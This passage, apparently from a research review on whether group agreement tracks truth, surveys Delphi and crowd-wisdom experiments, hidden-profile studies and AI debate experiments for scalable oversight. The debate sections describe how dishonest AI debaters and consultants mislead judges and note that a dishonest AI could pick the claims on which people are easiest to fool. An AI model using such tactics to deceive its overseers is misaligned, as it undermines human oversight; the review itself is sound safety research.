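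Changing the form of the question looked more promising. In one experiment, Dalkey asked 30 students for three numbers instead of one: the values that the truth had a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. After feedback, the median improved on ten questions and worsened on only one, the best result in the series. The experiment had no control group, so the extra care that the format requires is only one possible explanation.

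He also suspected that showing students the median tempted them to copy it. If each student learned only where she stood in the group, for instance that 80% of the others had given lower answers, she would have a reason to reconsider but no number to copy. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, tested this kind of feedback and found it no better than showing the median and quartiles. When they added a relevant fact to the usual feedback in the same study, accuracy rose by a statistically significant amount and students changed more of their answers.

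Dalkey had partly expected this result. All the feedback in his earlier experiments was opinion, and he thought that "piling opinion on opinion" might soon stop helping even if hard information kept helping. In the combined results, one new fact helped these students more than a day's delay or a page of other people's reasons, which suggests that information, time and discussion contribute very unequally to an idealization.

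### Delphi compared with talking and with averaging

Dalkey's students mostly did not talk to each other, and when they did, the results were usually no better. He divided ten graduate students who were working at RAND for the summer into two groups of five. Each group answered half of 20 questions by anonymous questionnaire and half in a structured discussion. The questionnaire gave the more accurate answer on 13 questions and the discussion on 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

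Campbell asked graduate students to forecast 16 economic indices. The Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 indices, and groups that could use any method were more accurate on two. Campbell then had the groups meet and agree on answers to a few of the questions. This made the forecasts worse in seven of nine cases for the Delphi groups, but better in six of nine for the others. So discussion may have helped mainly people who had not already learned one another's opinions in some other way.

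RAND also published Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and urged people to stop using it until experiments had established its principles. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), a review by Gene Rowe and George Wright, found that Delphi groups did better than statistical groups, whose members answer separately and never interact, in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. Delphi groups did better than ordinary interacting groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties.

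If Delphi made no difference and each study were a coin toss, Delphi would win 12 or more of 14 decided contests less than 1% of the time. It would win five or more of six about 11% of the time, so the evidence that it beats ordinary discussion is much weaker. This tally counts a tiny win the same as a large one, and studies that found no difference may never have been published. Still, by this count Delphi usually beat the statistical group, which is the average of independent answers.

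Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured procedures, which suggests that its particular combination of anonymity and rounds may not be essential. They noted that laboratory versions differ from the original idea in how much panellists know and what feedback they get. They saw theoretical and empirical reasons to think that a Delphi run to "ideal" specifications might do better than the laboratory versions. They may be right, but they are extrapolating from laboratory conditions to ideal ones, and the case for idealized agreement depends on the same kind of extrapolation.

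In a 2011 paper on forecasts of Australian rules football, Fergus Bolger and colleagues asked whether Delphi makes forecasts more accurate or simply induces consensus. For a panel to improve, the people who change their minds have to be mostly those who were wrong. This could happen if less confident people are both less accurate and more willing to change their answers. In the football study, less confident forecasters were more likely to change their forecasts, which gives some support to the second condition.

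A newer experiment did not find the same pattern. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, recruited 252 people online and asked them ten yes-or-no questions about future events, including whether Vladimir Putin would send troops into another country's territory. After answering, each participant saw between 6 and 18 answers that other people had given earlier, with their reasons, and could then revise their own. Participants did not change much more than one answer in ten in any condition. People who scored high on a test of open-minded thinking were more likely to change their answers, but people with low initial confidence were not. Changes for the better were about as common as changes for the worse, and neither the number of answers shown nor the variety of reasons affected accuracy.

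This result is weaker evidence against deliberation than it may seem, because the experimenters always showed a participant a two-to-one majority for the opposite answer, whether she was right or wrong. The headcount therefore carried no information about the truth, though it often would in a real panel, and participants could learn only from the reasons.

The reasons may have helped a little. Most participants started out right on eight of the ten questions, so more right answers could be lost than wrong ones corrected. Suppose 70 of 100 people are right at first and five switch in each direction. Then 7% of the people who were right switch, compared with 17% of those who were wrong. Equal numbers of good and bad changes can therefore hide a weak pull towards the truth, much like the one Dalkey found, but any such pull here was too weak to improve the group.

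### Why experiments on social influence disagree

The Zurich experiment by Lorenz and colleagues looks at first like a clear case of convergence without accuracy. The students' estimates converged even though they had no financial reason to conform. The group's error, measured from the geometric mean, fell only slightly, and the decrease was not statistically significant.

An outsider who asks the group for advice is also worse off. If the estimates bunch together around a wrong value, the truth is near the edge of their range or outside it, and an outsider who takes the range as a measure of uncertainty will be misled.

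However, with twelve sessions and two questions per condition, the experiment produced only 24 group answers for each kind of feedback. An experiment of that size can miss a modest improvement, so failing to find one does not show that there was none.

Even the slight improvement depended on how the experimenters chose to average the students' first guesses. On all six questions, the ordinary mean of those guesses was above the truth and the geometric mean was below it. Students who saw the ordinary mean and moved a little towards it were usually raising their answers, which was the right direction. A different choice of average could have had a different effect. The form of the feedback also affects how far people move. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* reports that people followed the average of others' estimates considerably more than a list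 of the separate estimates.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*. They randomly assigned people to one of three conditions. In a decentralized network, everyone could see the answers of the same number of others. In a centralized network, some people's answers were much more widely visible than the rest. A control group revised its answers without seeing anyone else's. The tasks included guessing the number of gumballs in a jar.

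In the decentralized networks, the group's average became more accurate. In the centralized ones, as Becker (2018) explains in a dissertation of the same name, the group's accuracy depended on the accuracy of its central members. We would expect the second result from Golub and Jackson's theorem about influence. Simple averaging doesn't explain the first, because the group's average would not change if everyone had equal influence and was equally willing to revise their answers.

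The difference arose because people whose first guesses were worse revised them more, which gave the better guesses more weight in the final average even though everyone had the same number of neighbours. This is the same mechanism as Dalkey's, seen nearly fifty years later with a different procedure. Madirolas and de Polavieja propose using it deliberately by giving more weight to people who resist social influence. This works only if the people who resist are also more accurate. That is plausible for gumballs, where a person who counted a layer has some reason to trust her answer. Where confidence comes from temperament or ideology, the same process would give the most weight to the wrong people.

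The disagreement is also partly about which average to use as the baseline. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* reanalyses data from four experiments with 2,885 participants and 54 estimation tasks, including the Zurich data and Becker and colleagues'. It compares the ordinary mean of each group's answers before and after interaction. Interaction tended to improve the mean when the first guesses had a long tail of very high values, and to make it worse when they were more evenly scattered.

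Answers often have a long tail. Dalkey's first answers had one, and *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* reports the same shape for most of 32 factual questions. Suppose the truth is 120, nine people guess 100 and one guesses 10,000. The mean is 1,090. If the tenth person sees the other answers and comes down to 200, the mean falls to 110, and its error drops from 970 to 10. The median is 100 both before and after. Seeing the other answers improved the mean by correcting one extreme guess, but taking the median of the first answers would have limited that guess's effect without a second round.

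Some of the reported benefit of social influence therefore comes from comparing it with a bad way of averaging. This objection doesn't apply to Dalkey's result, because he used medians throughout, which may also help to explain why his gains were small. Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer, the last of whom also worked on the Zurich experiment, draw a more radical conclusion in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012). They reproduced earlier findings with a simple model of people's estimates drifting towards each other, and argue that it makes no sense to ask whether social influence is good or bad for crowds in general, because the effect depends on how diverse and accurate the crowd is to begin with. People who rely on a crowd for an answer don't know its initial accuracy, so they can't tell whether social influence will help.

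The large experiment by Navajas and colleagues (2018) differs from the others in two ways that favour discussion. Its groups of five could give reasons, and each group talked separately. The average of the groups' agreed answers was substantially more accurate than the average of the audience's first answers. The average of just four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of people's independent answers.

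Keeping the groups separate probably matters as much as letting people talk. Once five people have agreed, their answers count as one opinion, and if a persuasive member has misled them, they all share the error. Four groups that never met are misled by different people, so their errors can partly cancel. In the Zurich sessions, all twelve students saw the same information, and the researchers measured the effect on that one group. A single panel that deliberates until it agrees is more like the Zurich sessions than Navajas and colleagues' experiment, however well informed its members are.

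### When one person can show the answer

A student who knows how many telephones there were in Africa has no way to prove it to the rest of her group. For some other problems, anyone can check the solution once somebody has found it. The best-known example is the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason invented in the 1960s. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. Participants are asked which cards they have to turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

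Most people choose E, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. People find this hard to see alone, but one sentence is enough to explain it.

In a 1998 study, David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the task to 143 undergraduates. Of those who worked alone, 9% got it right, compared with 75% of the 20 groups of five or six who discussed it. Discussion did far better than voting would have, because a majority vote among five people who each have a 9% chance of being right would succeed less than 1% of the time. Condorcet's theorem predicts that voting will lower accuracy on a question like this.

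Some groups also seem to have worked out an answer that none of their members started with. If one student in eleven knows the answer, a group of five or six has only about a 40% chance of including such a student. This conclusion holds unless the figure for individuals, which comes from three students out of 32, is far too low.

Patrick Laughlin and his colleagues studied when a correct minority wins in this way. On mathematical problems, a single correct member was usually enough to convince the group. On vocabulary and general knowledge, she usually needed at least one supporter. On matters of judgment with no demonstrable answer, the larger faction tended to win. In 1986, Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out four conditions for an answer to be demonstrable:

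1. The members share a system for judging answers, such as arithmetic.
2. They have enough information to solve the problem.
3. Those who are wrong can recognise the right answer when someone proposes it.
4. The person who is right has the ability, motivation and time to show it.

Idealization can give people more information and time, and a better chance of following an argument if it includes training or patient explanation. It can't so easily give them a shared system for judging answers, and without one these other conditions can't help them recognize the right answer. When a group has such a system, it can converge because its members have seen that an answer is right, so a different answer would not have won, as tracking the truth requires. Otherwise the group may still converge, as Dalkey's students did, mostly by moving towards the median.

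Most questions that people would put to an expert panel fall between the selection task and the telephones. An argument about economic policy, for example, is partly arithmetic, and a good discussion might settle the arithmetic correctly while the majority decides the rest.

### Information that stays hidden

Demonstration also requires someone to bring up the relevant facts. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus published an experiment in which groups of four students chose among three imaginary candidates for student president. One candidate was clearly the best given all the information. In some groups, every student read all of it. In others, Stasser and Titus divided it so that each student's share made another candidate look better, although the four shares together contained everything. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

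In a simplified version, candidate A has eight strengths and candidate B has four. All four students know B's four strengths, but each knows only two of A's, with no overlap between students. Every student therefore prefers B, by four strengths to two. If they pooled what they knew, they would see that A is better, by eight to four.

When every member had all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate, but fewer than a quarter did when the information was divided among the members. The students could talk freely and together had every fact they needed, but they mostly discussed what they all already knew.

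Part of the reason is that a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. If each student has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact that all four know comes up 76% of the time, and a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. Since everyone arrives preferring B, the facts that come up seem to confirm what each of them thought. Their agreement before the discussion looks like four independent judgments, but it comes largely from the same four facts.

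Many later experiments found the same result. A 2012 meta-analysis by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod covered 65 studies with more than 3,000 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the solution than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups that brought up more of the information that only one member had made better decisions. Meeting through a computer instead of face to face made no overall difference.

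This resembles the problem of Alice and Bob's coins, where exchanging conclusions was not enough but exchanging evidence would have settled the matter at once. The groups that read everything did well, so the failure lies in the discussion rather than in people's ability to judge a candidate. If idealized agreement means giving every member all the relevant information directly, hidden profiles disappear, but somebody has to decide what is relevant and gather it, which is often the hard part. If it relies instead on long discussion to bring out what each person knows, these experiments suggest that the group may agree long before that information comes out.

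### From students to experts

Nearly all of these experiments used students or online volunteers, and most used trivia questions. A few such groups are enough to show that people can converge, grow confident and still be wrong, or that discussion can produce an answer no member had at the start. The experiments are much less useful for estimating how often either happens on a real expert panel, because the people and the questions are different.

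Experts know more, so their answers should be drawn more strongly toward the truth. Dalkey found a hint of this in Campbell's forecasts of economic indices, a subject on which people have much more information than they do on telephones in Africa. The median answers of Dalkey's own students had errors well above what random scatter would produce, a sign of shared error. The errors in Campbell's data were only slightly above that level, though there were too few forecasts to be sure. A panel with better information may therefore start with less shared error, so convergence may be less risky for it.

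Specialists in a field have often read the same textbooks and learned the same methods, while Dalkey's students at least had different majors. In his experiments, humanities students estimated more accurately than hard science students, the reverse of what he expected. This is weak evidence that training in one kind of problem does not automatically carry over to another.

Students and experts also differ in motivation. A student loses nothing by abandoning her guess about suicides or gumballs, but an expert who has defended a position in print for twenty years may hold out for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Dalkey's explanation of why medians improve depends on a link between holding out and accuracy. Experts may also have less chance to learn from their mistakes. Dalkey told one group of students the true answer after every question, so they learned within minutes how wrong they had been.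 Their individual first answers improved as they went along, but the group's median showed no clear improvement.

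## Experiments in which people judge debates

Every member of the laboratory groups wanted the right answer, but in a debate experiment one of the two advocates must try to persuade the judge of a wrong one. The other advocate is meant to expose the errors, so that a judge who couldn't have found the right answer herself can still recognise it. Debate therefore relies on answers being easier to recognise than to find, as with Wason's card problem, which most students could not solve alone even though they could follow the solution.

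### The design and the early results

An experimenter takes a question with a known answer and pairs that answer with a plausible wrong one. One advocate argues for each answer, and the experimenter counts how often a judge picks the right one. A judge who guessed would be right half the time.

Experiments usually compare judges who see a debate with unaided judges, whose accuracy shows how much they already knew or could guess, and with judges in consultancy, where half the consultants argue for the wrong answer. A judge who believed every consultant would do no better than guessing, so consultancy helps her only if she can tell honest consultants from dishonest ones.

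Early experiments were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who knew a long text to write the most convincing case they could for a right answer and for a wrong one. These arguments did not help people who had not read the whole text. This was hardly a debate, since neither side replied to the other. The team added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), but judges still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

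Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success. They used hard questions about science-fiction stories, hid the stories from the judge and recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. Debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and chose when to stop. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Some questions were ambiguous or had a faulty answer key, so the researchers estimated that the highest achievable score was about 92.5%.

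When GPT-4 argued instead of humans, debate had no advantage over consultancy (judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy), partly because GPT-4 argued poorly for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when an AI consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 60% when a human consultant did.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design with more persuasive AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% unaided. Letting judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy.

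### What a hidden text tests

Hiding the text is a practical way to start with ignorant judges, because nobody can know what happens in an obscure story without reading it. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge's opening probability was between 45% and 55%.

Verifying quotes also makes the debate largely a contest of evidence. The judge sees little of the story (about 3.5% in the debates between people), but the parts she sees are certainly genuine. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotes, the dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way to find out.

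This resembles a hidden profile in which one member wants the decisive fact to stay hidden and another wants to reveal it. In consultancy, only the first is present. Of the mistakes judges made with human consultants, 52% involved a failure to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. These experiments therefore show that rivalry can bring out evidence that ordinary discussion misses.

In oversight, by contrast, a reviewer can often see all of a long proof or research project but still can't tell whether it is right. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiments to mathematics, coding, logic and images, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. However, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* summarises the results, when no information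 was hidden from the judge, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. It could even make the judge less accurate if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

Beating consultancy is thus a much lower bar than beating an unaided judge.

### Judges who already have an opinion

People usually have stronger prior opinions about a disputed question than about a story they haven't read. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. GPT-4o presented the arguments and had access to sources.

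Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Mainstream and sceptical judges each gained about seven points from debate. With consultancy, mainstream judges fell from 63% to 56%, while sceptics rose from 59% to 64%. Among sceptics, the difference between debate and consultancy was small enough to be due to chance.

Consultancy did so badly because judges were usually wrong when the consultant argued for the wrong answer. In the published breakdown, 37% of final verdicts were right in those cases, compared with 84% when the consultant argued for the right answer. An equal mix of the two gives 60%. If consultants had been right more than about 70% of the time, and judges had responded to them in the same way, consultancy would have overtaken debate.

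An adviser who is usually honest may therefore be more useful than a debate if only average accuracy matters. But the experimenters wanted to see what happens when the adviser is wrong and the judge can't tell. Among judges who were right at first and then heard a consultant argue for the wrong answer, about half changed their minds.

Debate also improved the judges' confidence ratings, but not by enough to make them useful. Their Brier score was 0.335 after consultancy, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying "50%" every time, and 0.231 after debate. But a judge who was right 70% of the time and rated every answer at 70% would have scored 0.21, so the variation in people's confidence made their scores worse. Some judges may not have read the 0-to-100 scale as a probability.

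### Measuring the same people before and after

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a larger test of whether people abandon mistaken beliefs. The researchers analysed 507 people's judgments on ten topics in science and technology, with ten specific questions on each. They kept a rough balance between people who held a correct general belief about the topic and people who held a wrong one, such as that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which each made three short statements. They knew more than the judges, but had no text that was hidden from them.

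Each person chose between two statements before and after reading. Among the 92 people who read a debate, the number who were right rose from 38 (41.3%) to 53 (57.6%). Among the 80 who talked to a consultant, it fell from 41 (51.3%) to 39 (48.8%).

The changes of mind are more informative than the totals. After a debate, 19 of the 54 people who had been wrong switched to the right answer (35%), and 4 of the 38 who had been right switched away from it (11%). After consultancy, the figures were 16 of 39 (41%) and 18 of 41 (44%). So after debate, people switched to the right answer at more than three times the rate they switched away from it, while after consultancy the two rates were about equal. Dalkey's students also tended to move toward the truth, but only weakly.

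People's confidence rose more after consultancy (from 57 to 73 out of 100) than after debate (from 58 to 68), even though they learned nothing from consultancy.

Debate improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but only to 57.6%. With 92 judges, the margin of error is about ten points, so they may have done no better than chance. Accuracy rose from 20% to 44% among people who started with a wrong general belief, which is still worse than guessing. In a separate group tested on a related question instead of the one debated, 58.4% were right, which was not significantly better than chance.

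There are also reasons to doubt how far these numbers carry over to other questions.

- The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no expert in the subjects checked them. One statement that they count as true is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The debater who defended it described a ban on flights over US territory, which is narrower.
- The groups were small. Once divided by starting belief, they had between 32 and 77 people, and none of the gains within those smaller groups was significant after correction for the number of tests.
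- The debaters argued for fixed statements. A dishonest AI could choose the claims on which people are easiest to fool, as in the theoretical worry about a debate that takes place entirely within the 1% of questions that people get wrong.

The rules may also have made the wrong side easier to beat. Its debater had to stay consistent with the false general belief, so it sometimes had to argue that commercial supersonic aircraft did not work, even though the judges may have heard of Concorde. Without that rule, the debater would probably have chosen a lie that was harder to spot.

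### Voting compared with more discussion

A scheme that relies on idealized approval would probably consult several judges. They could vote separately, or they could talk until they agree.

To test voting, the researchers formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate but never met. The majority's accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by the judges' confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest figure for any human procedure in the study.

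These gains of 19 points are much larger than debate's effect on individuals, mostly because of the arithmetic of majority voting. The members of these groups gained 13 points on average. If they started at 48.5%, the average for all the human judges in the study, and ended at 61.5%, then by Condorcet's formula a majority of three would go from 48% to 67%, which is also a gain of 19 points. Voting magnifies any change in individual accuracy that crosses 50%. Confidence weighting added little beyond that, getting 47 of the 72 groups right, compared with 45 for a simple majority.

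Discussion among the judges did not make them more accurate. In another part of the study, 127 people read a debate, gave their answers and then talked for three to ten minutes in small online chat rooms, where a coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. Before talking, 80 of them were right (63.0%), and afterwards 79 were (62.2%). Their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Other participants talked with two AI models instead, and their accuracy rose by three points, which could easily be chance.

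This seems to conflict with the findings of Navajas and colleagues, whose groups improved their estimates by talking. Those groups probably improved partly because they pooled what each member happened to know. The people in the chat rooms had just read the same six short statements, so they had little to tell one another that wasn't already in the debate. A person who was right also couldn't easily demonstrate it, because the debaters were everyone's only source for the facts.

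### AI judges

People could not judge every output of a widely used AI system, so many schemes would have a weaker AI model do most of the judging. The same researchers tested several such models as judges. The models could already answer most of the questions correctly, and debate had no consistent effect on their accuracy. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

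To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers also instructed AI judges to hold either a correct or a wrong general view. When the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, debate made them more extreme. Panels of three judges with the correct view went from 91% right to 97%, while panels with the wrong view went from 11% to 4%. Each judge apparently accepted the parts of the debate that supported its view.

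Discussion within the panel brought the three judges' views closer together again, but requiring them to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The drop occurred in panels where two of the three judges held the correct view, where accuracy fell from 93% to 82%.

The judges tended to give in to the majority. When consensus wasn't required, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time and judges in the majority 8% of the time. When it was required, the figures were 54% and 5%. Minority judges who had been given the correct view abandoned the right answer at least as often as those given the wrong view adopted it. Agreement on a panel like this therefore shows little beyond which side started with two votes.

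Discussion raised the accuracy of a panel of seven judges from 58% to 64% when the panel mixed different models, but slightly lowered it when the judges were identical. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that copies of one model make highly correlated errors. But the mixed judges also had different personas, with attributes such as religion and political party, so the variety of either models or personas could explain the improvement.

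All the results with assigned views need some caution, because each judge was told to answer from its given perspective but also to revise it for sufficiently strong reasons. An AI judge that kept a wrong answer may have done so to follow the first instruction, not because it was unpersuaded. Rahman and colleagues got better results with personas based on real kinds of people. Their AI judges reached 78.5% accuracy on the COVID-19 claims, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

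### A critic who knows more than the judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied what a debater can add when the judge can see the whole problem. They used programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution and defended it, a critic (another copy of that model) said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition, consultancy, had no critic. No model had to argue for an answer it thought was wrong, which makes this version of consultancy a stronger and fairer baseline.

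The researchers tried five pairs of models and scored the judges, giving equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones. The critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no difference for the other two. It helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said instead of merely reporting it. With one of the unsuccessful pairs, the judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 31% with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the two conditions always occurred together, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

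The critic's opening statement produced the whole improvement, and the rebuttals changed almost no verdicts. In the three successful pairs, the judge's final score was within three points of the critic's, so a judge who copied the critic would have done about as well. Following the critic is useful as long as the critic is honest, and none of these critics had instructions to mislead.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, compared debate with collaboration on 620 expert-level exam questions on which two strong AI models disagreed and one was right. In the debate condition, each model had to defend its first answer. In the collaborative condition, the two looked for the premise or step that divided them, and either could adopt the other's answer. Weak AI judges, who were right 19.6% of the time on their own, reached 49.2% with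 debate and 62.1% with collaboration. They also did better than with debate, reaching 57.0%, when the two models made their cases separately without reading each other's.

Somebody who had learned which model in each pair was stronger could have done slightly better than the collaboration by using that model's answers from before the discussion. Those answers were right 64.6% of the time, and the stronger model was the same on all three exams.

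Agreement between the two models was also almost no evidence that their answer was right. They reached a consensus on at least 96% of the questions, whether or not they had found the right answer, and more than a third of the questions ended with a wrong verdict. Jiang and colleagues call a false consensus an "agreement trap". One of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so its judgment had almost no effect on the verdict. With more capable judges, debate did about three points better than collaboration.

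### Why the studies differ

The four main studies with human judges gave these results, in percentages of correct answers:

| Study | What the judge lacked | Unaided, or before | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | The story | Not tested | 74 | 84 |
| Khan and colleagues | The story | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Specialist knowledge | 63 (debate), 61 (consultancy) | 60 | 70 |
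| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Specialist knowledge | 41 (debate), 51 (consultancy) | 49 | 58 |

The gap in information between debaters and judges explains much of the pattern in these results. Judges were most accurate when debaters had decisive evidence and could prove it was genuine. In the technology debates, the AI debaters also told human judges things they did not know, such as when Concorde began flying, but without verified quotes, the judges had to decide whom to believe. Most AI judges already knew those facts, which may be why debate helped them little.

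A gap in ability between debaters and judge has a less consistent effect. Debaters seem to need more ability than the judge to have anything to offer, but a judge who is too weak can't follow or check them. The researchers who tested both people and AI models suggest that debate works best when the gap is moderate. Their human judges don't fit this pattern well, since they were presumably the furthest behind the debaters but still benefited from debate.

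Prior beliefs mattered in both studies that measured them. People who began with a wrong belief about technology moved a long way towards the truth, while AI judges assigned a wrong belief often moved further from the truth. People's opinions about supersonic aircraft may be weak enough that a few facts can change them. Neither study tested beliefs that are part of someone's identity or livelihood.

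Much of the apparent benefit of debate may come from hearing both sides rather than from the debaters' replies to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates these effects, using debaters trained to win. On hard questions, judges were right 56.7% of the time with one consultant, 62.0% with two consultants who argued separately for opposing answers, and 65.7% with debate. Adding a second consultant therefore accounted for more than half of the gain. On easy questions, judges were right about 82% of the time with either debate or two separate consultants.

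Finally, the debaters in nearly all these experiments either had the answer in front of them or probably knew it. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), AI models debated 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. The models were more persuasive when they argued for the side they had favoured before the debate. If the same is true of factual questions, debate leads judges towards what the debaters believe. This leads judges to the truth when the debaters know the answer, but if both debaters believe the same wrong answer, the one arguing for it would have the advantage. Experimenters could test this with questions that the debaters get wrong.

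### How accurate oversight would have to be

An accuracy of 88% looks high in an experiment where half the answers are wrong, but less so where few are. If an AI system proposes 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful, a judge who is right about 88% of each kind approves about one harmful action and blocks about 119 harmless ones. A judge who is right 58% of the time approves about four harmful actions and blocks over 400 harmless ones. Whether these error rates are tolerable depends on how much harm one mistake can do.

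More judges could help if their mistakes were independent. A majority of eleven independent judges, each right 88% of the time, would be wrong on fewer than one question in 1,000. But judges of the same debate hear the same arguments, so if the honest debater leaves out a crucial quotation, all eleven lack it. In 46% of the wrong verdicts on Michael and colleagues' human debates, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence. Khan and colleagues likewise found that weak arguments from the honest side were the most common cause of error. Holding several separate debates should help more than adding judges to one, provided the honest debater doesn't overlook the same evidence each time.

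Another option is to act only on confident verdicts. When Khan and colleagues kept only verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, accuracy rose to 94% and 65% of the questions remained. The other studies are less encouraging. Michael and colleagues' judges were right only 88% of the time when they were at least 95% sure. On the technology questions, just over a quarter of judges had a confidence of 85 or more, and they were right 75% of the time.

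*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* works out what a reviewer who sometimes makes mistakes would have to do to meet a strict limit on error. She checks the AI's claim one detail at a time and rejects it at the first failed check. If a false claim has a one in two chance of surviving each check, ten checks reduce its chance of acceptance to 1 in 1,024. But true claims have to survive the same ten checks, so if she wrongly fails a true claim in 2% of checks, she will reject 18% of true claims, and more checks will increase that share.

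The calculation also requires a guarantee that each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however cleverly the AI responds. Someone reviewing a conference schedule can get that guarantee by picking a requirement at random and comparing it with the records. The judges in the debate experiments had no such guarantee, because the debaters largely decided which evidence the judges saw.

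## Expert elicitation scored on seed questions

Before relying on experts' answers to questions nobody can check, an organisation can test the experts on similar questions whose answers it can check. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, based a method of expert elicitation on this idea in the late 1980s. He called it the classical model because it treats each expert's probabilities as a hypothesis to test against data, as in classical statistics. Organisations have since used it for questions about nuclear safety, food-borne disease, melting ice sheets and the volcano on Montserrat.

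The method aims for what Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, call rational consensus. The group agrees on a procedure before knowing the result, and nobody has to adopt that result as a personal opinion. The method does not aim for agreement among the experts, which Cooke and Goossens argue comes through science itself and can't be produced in advance by a panel.

### From percentiles to weights

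For each quantity, an expert gives three numbers, her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. These divide the possible values into four intervals, and she in effect claims that the true value has a 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% chance, respectively, of falling in them. The organisers then use her answers to the seed questions to give her a weight.

1. The calibration score compares how many true values fell in each interval with how many should have. It is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, through bad luck, do at least as badly.
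2. The information score measures how concentrated her probabilities are, compared with spreading them evenly over the whole plausible range. Narrow intervals score higher whether or not they contain the truth.
3. Her weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. It is zero if her calibration score falls below a cut-off, which the organisers set where the combined answer scores best.
4. The combined answer is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

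Suppose Carol and Dan sit on a panel that answers ten seed questions. To keep the arithmetic simple, each question's plausible range runs from 0 to 100, and each expert gives the same percentiles for all ten questions. The true values are 12, 24, 31, 41, 47, 53, 58, 62, 70 and 77.

| | Carol | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Percentiles (5th, 50th, 95th) | 20, 50, 80 | 35, 50, 65 |
| True values in each interval | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 3, 2, 3, 2 |
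| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.014 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 0.79 |
| Product | 0.155 | 0.011 |
| Weight | 93% | 7% |

To calculate the calibration score, the organisers compare *s*, the share of true values in an interval, with *p*, the share that should be there. They add up *s* × ln(*s*/*p*) over the four intervals and multiply by twice the number of questions, which gives 1.5 for Carol and 10.6 for Dan. By the usual chi-square approximation, a perfectly calibrated expert would get 1.5 or more 68% of the time and 10.6 or more only 1.4% of the time.

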